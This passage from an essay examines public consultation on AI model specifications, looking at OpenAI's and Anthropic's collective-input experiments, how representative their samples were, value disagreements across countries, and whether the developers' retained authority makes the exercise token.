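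OpenAI says that the higher a rule stands in its hierarchy, the less likely the company is to adopt a public proposal to change it. The public therefore has the least influence over firm limits, which users cannot override. The company has good reasons for caution, because many of these limits protect people outside the conversation, and a survey majority should not be able to remove that protection. This is a much stronger argument against letting the public remove limits than against letting people propose new ones or asking whether they find the official reasons convincing.

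### Who gets asked

Critics can fairly say that 1,000 people cannot represent everyone who uses AI. A third of OpenAI's participants were in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged fewer than 40 each. A national percentage based on 38 people would have a margin of error of about 16 points, even if the researchers had drawn them at random. People who can't read English were missing. Anthropic's experiment was narrower still, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticize it for including only Americans.

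A defender can reply that these were early trials meant to test a procedure, and that even an unrepresentative group can find an ambiguous sentence. That defends the adopted clarification about political content, but not treating the 80% figure as a measure of what people in general think. Developers can make the input more representative by drawing larger national samples and translating the materials. For the girl's case, they would also need to recruit teenagers specifically, with parental consent and clinical support, because ordinary panels are unlikely to include many.

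Better sampling would also reveal more disagreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied the wishes of 1,500 people from 75 countries. Of these, 49% asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted unpopular views. They also cite a study in which participants in several countries wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerians meant that its output should be good, while the Japanese and Germans meant that it should adapt to the student. A sentence promising "accessible" AI would have pleased all of them but given a model very little guidance.

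OpenAI suggests it might eventually offer several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. That could work for how directly an assistant speaks, but some disagreements affect people other than the user. In one of OpenAI's prompts, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The short version of participants' criteria includes affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as others. Many families would reject that, and a default made for them might satisfy the parent at the expense of a gay child. Several defaults are easier to defend when they all respect the same firm limits, such as never encouraging a parent to shame or reject a child. Someone still has to choose those limits, and a vote in each country would not produce a common set.

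### Who decides

OpenAI selected the prompts, generated the replies, built the ranker, wrote the drafts and made the final decisions. It could have unintentionally influenced the outcome at each step. For example, participants could prefer one reply about erotica to another, but they could not change the subject to something they considered more urgent. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) observes that the provider, not the people surveyed, keeps the ultimate authority.

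There are good arguments for some of this control. OpenAI is responsible for what its product does, and it can see risks that nobody can judge from four replies on a screen. Participants who liked tailored political messages were thinking about one message, while OpenAI had to consider millions. It also released the data, so outsiders can repeat the analysis and dispute its conclusions, but they can't add a prompt or reverse a decision. An independent organization could choose some of the prompts, and OpenAI could promise in advance to answer every proposal that passes a certain level of support. Both steps would leave the final decision with the people accountable for it.

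The harshest criticism of such exercises is that they are token participation, in which the company gets credit for listening and then does what it had planned. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's best-documented change clarified an existing rule. Americans wrote a whole constitution for Anthropic in 2023, but its clearest trace in a released product was one principle about disability. OpenAI itself worries that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate, because people find it hard to follow.

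Still, OpenAI published the proposals it refused, which a company that only wanted credit would have little reason to do. When a refusal comes with a reason, critics can dispute that reason, and they can ask later about proposals that were postponed. Outsiders could test the charge that consultation is token more easily if they had the developer write down beforehand what it expects to put in the specification. They could then count the passages that differ from this prediction because of what participants said, and check whether the model's behavior also changed. If several rounds produced no such passages, critics would be right to call the exercise token.
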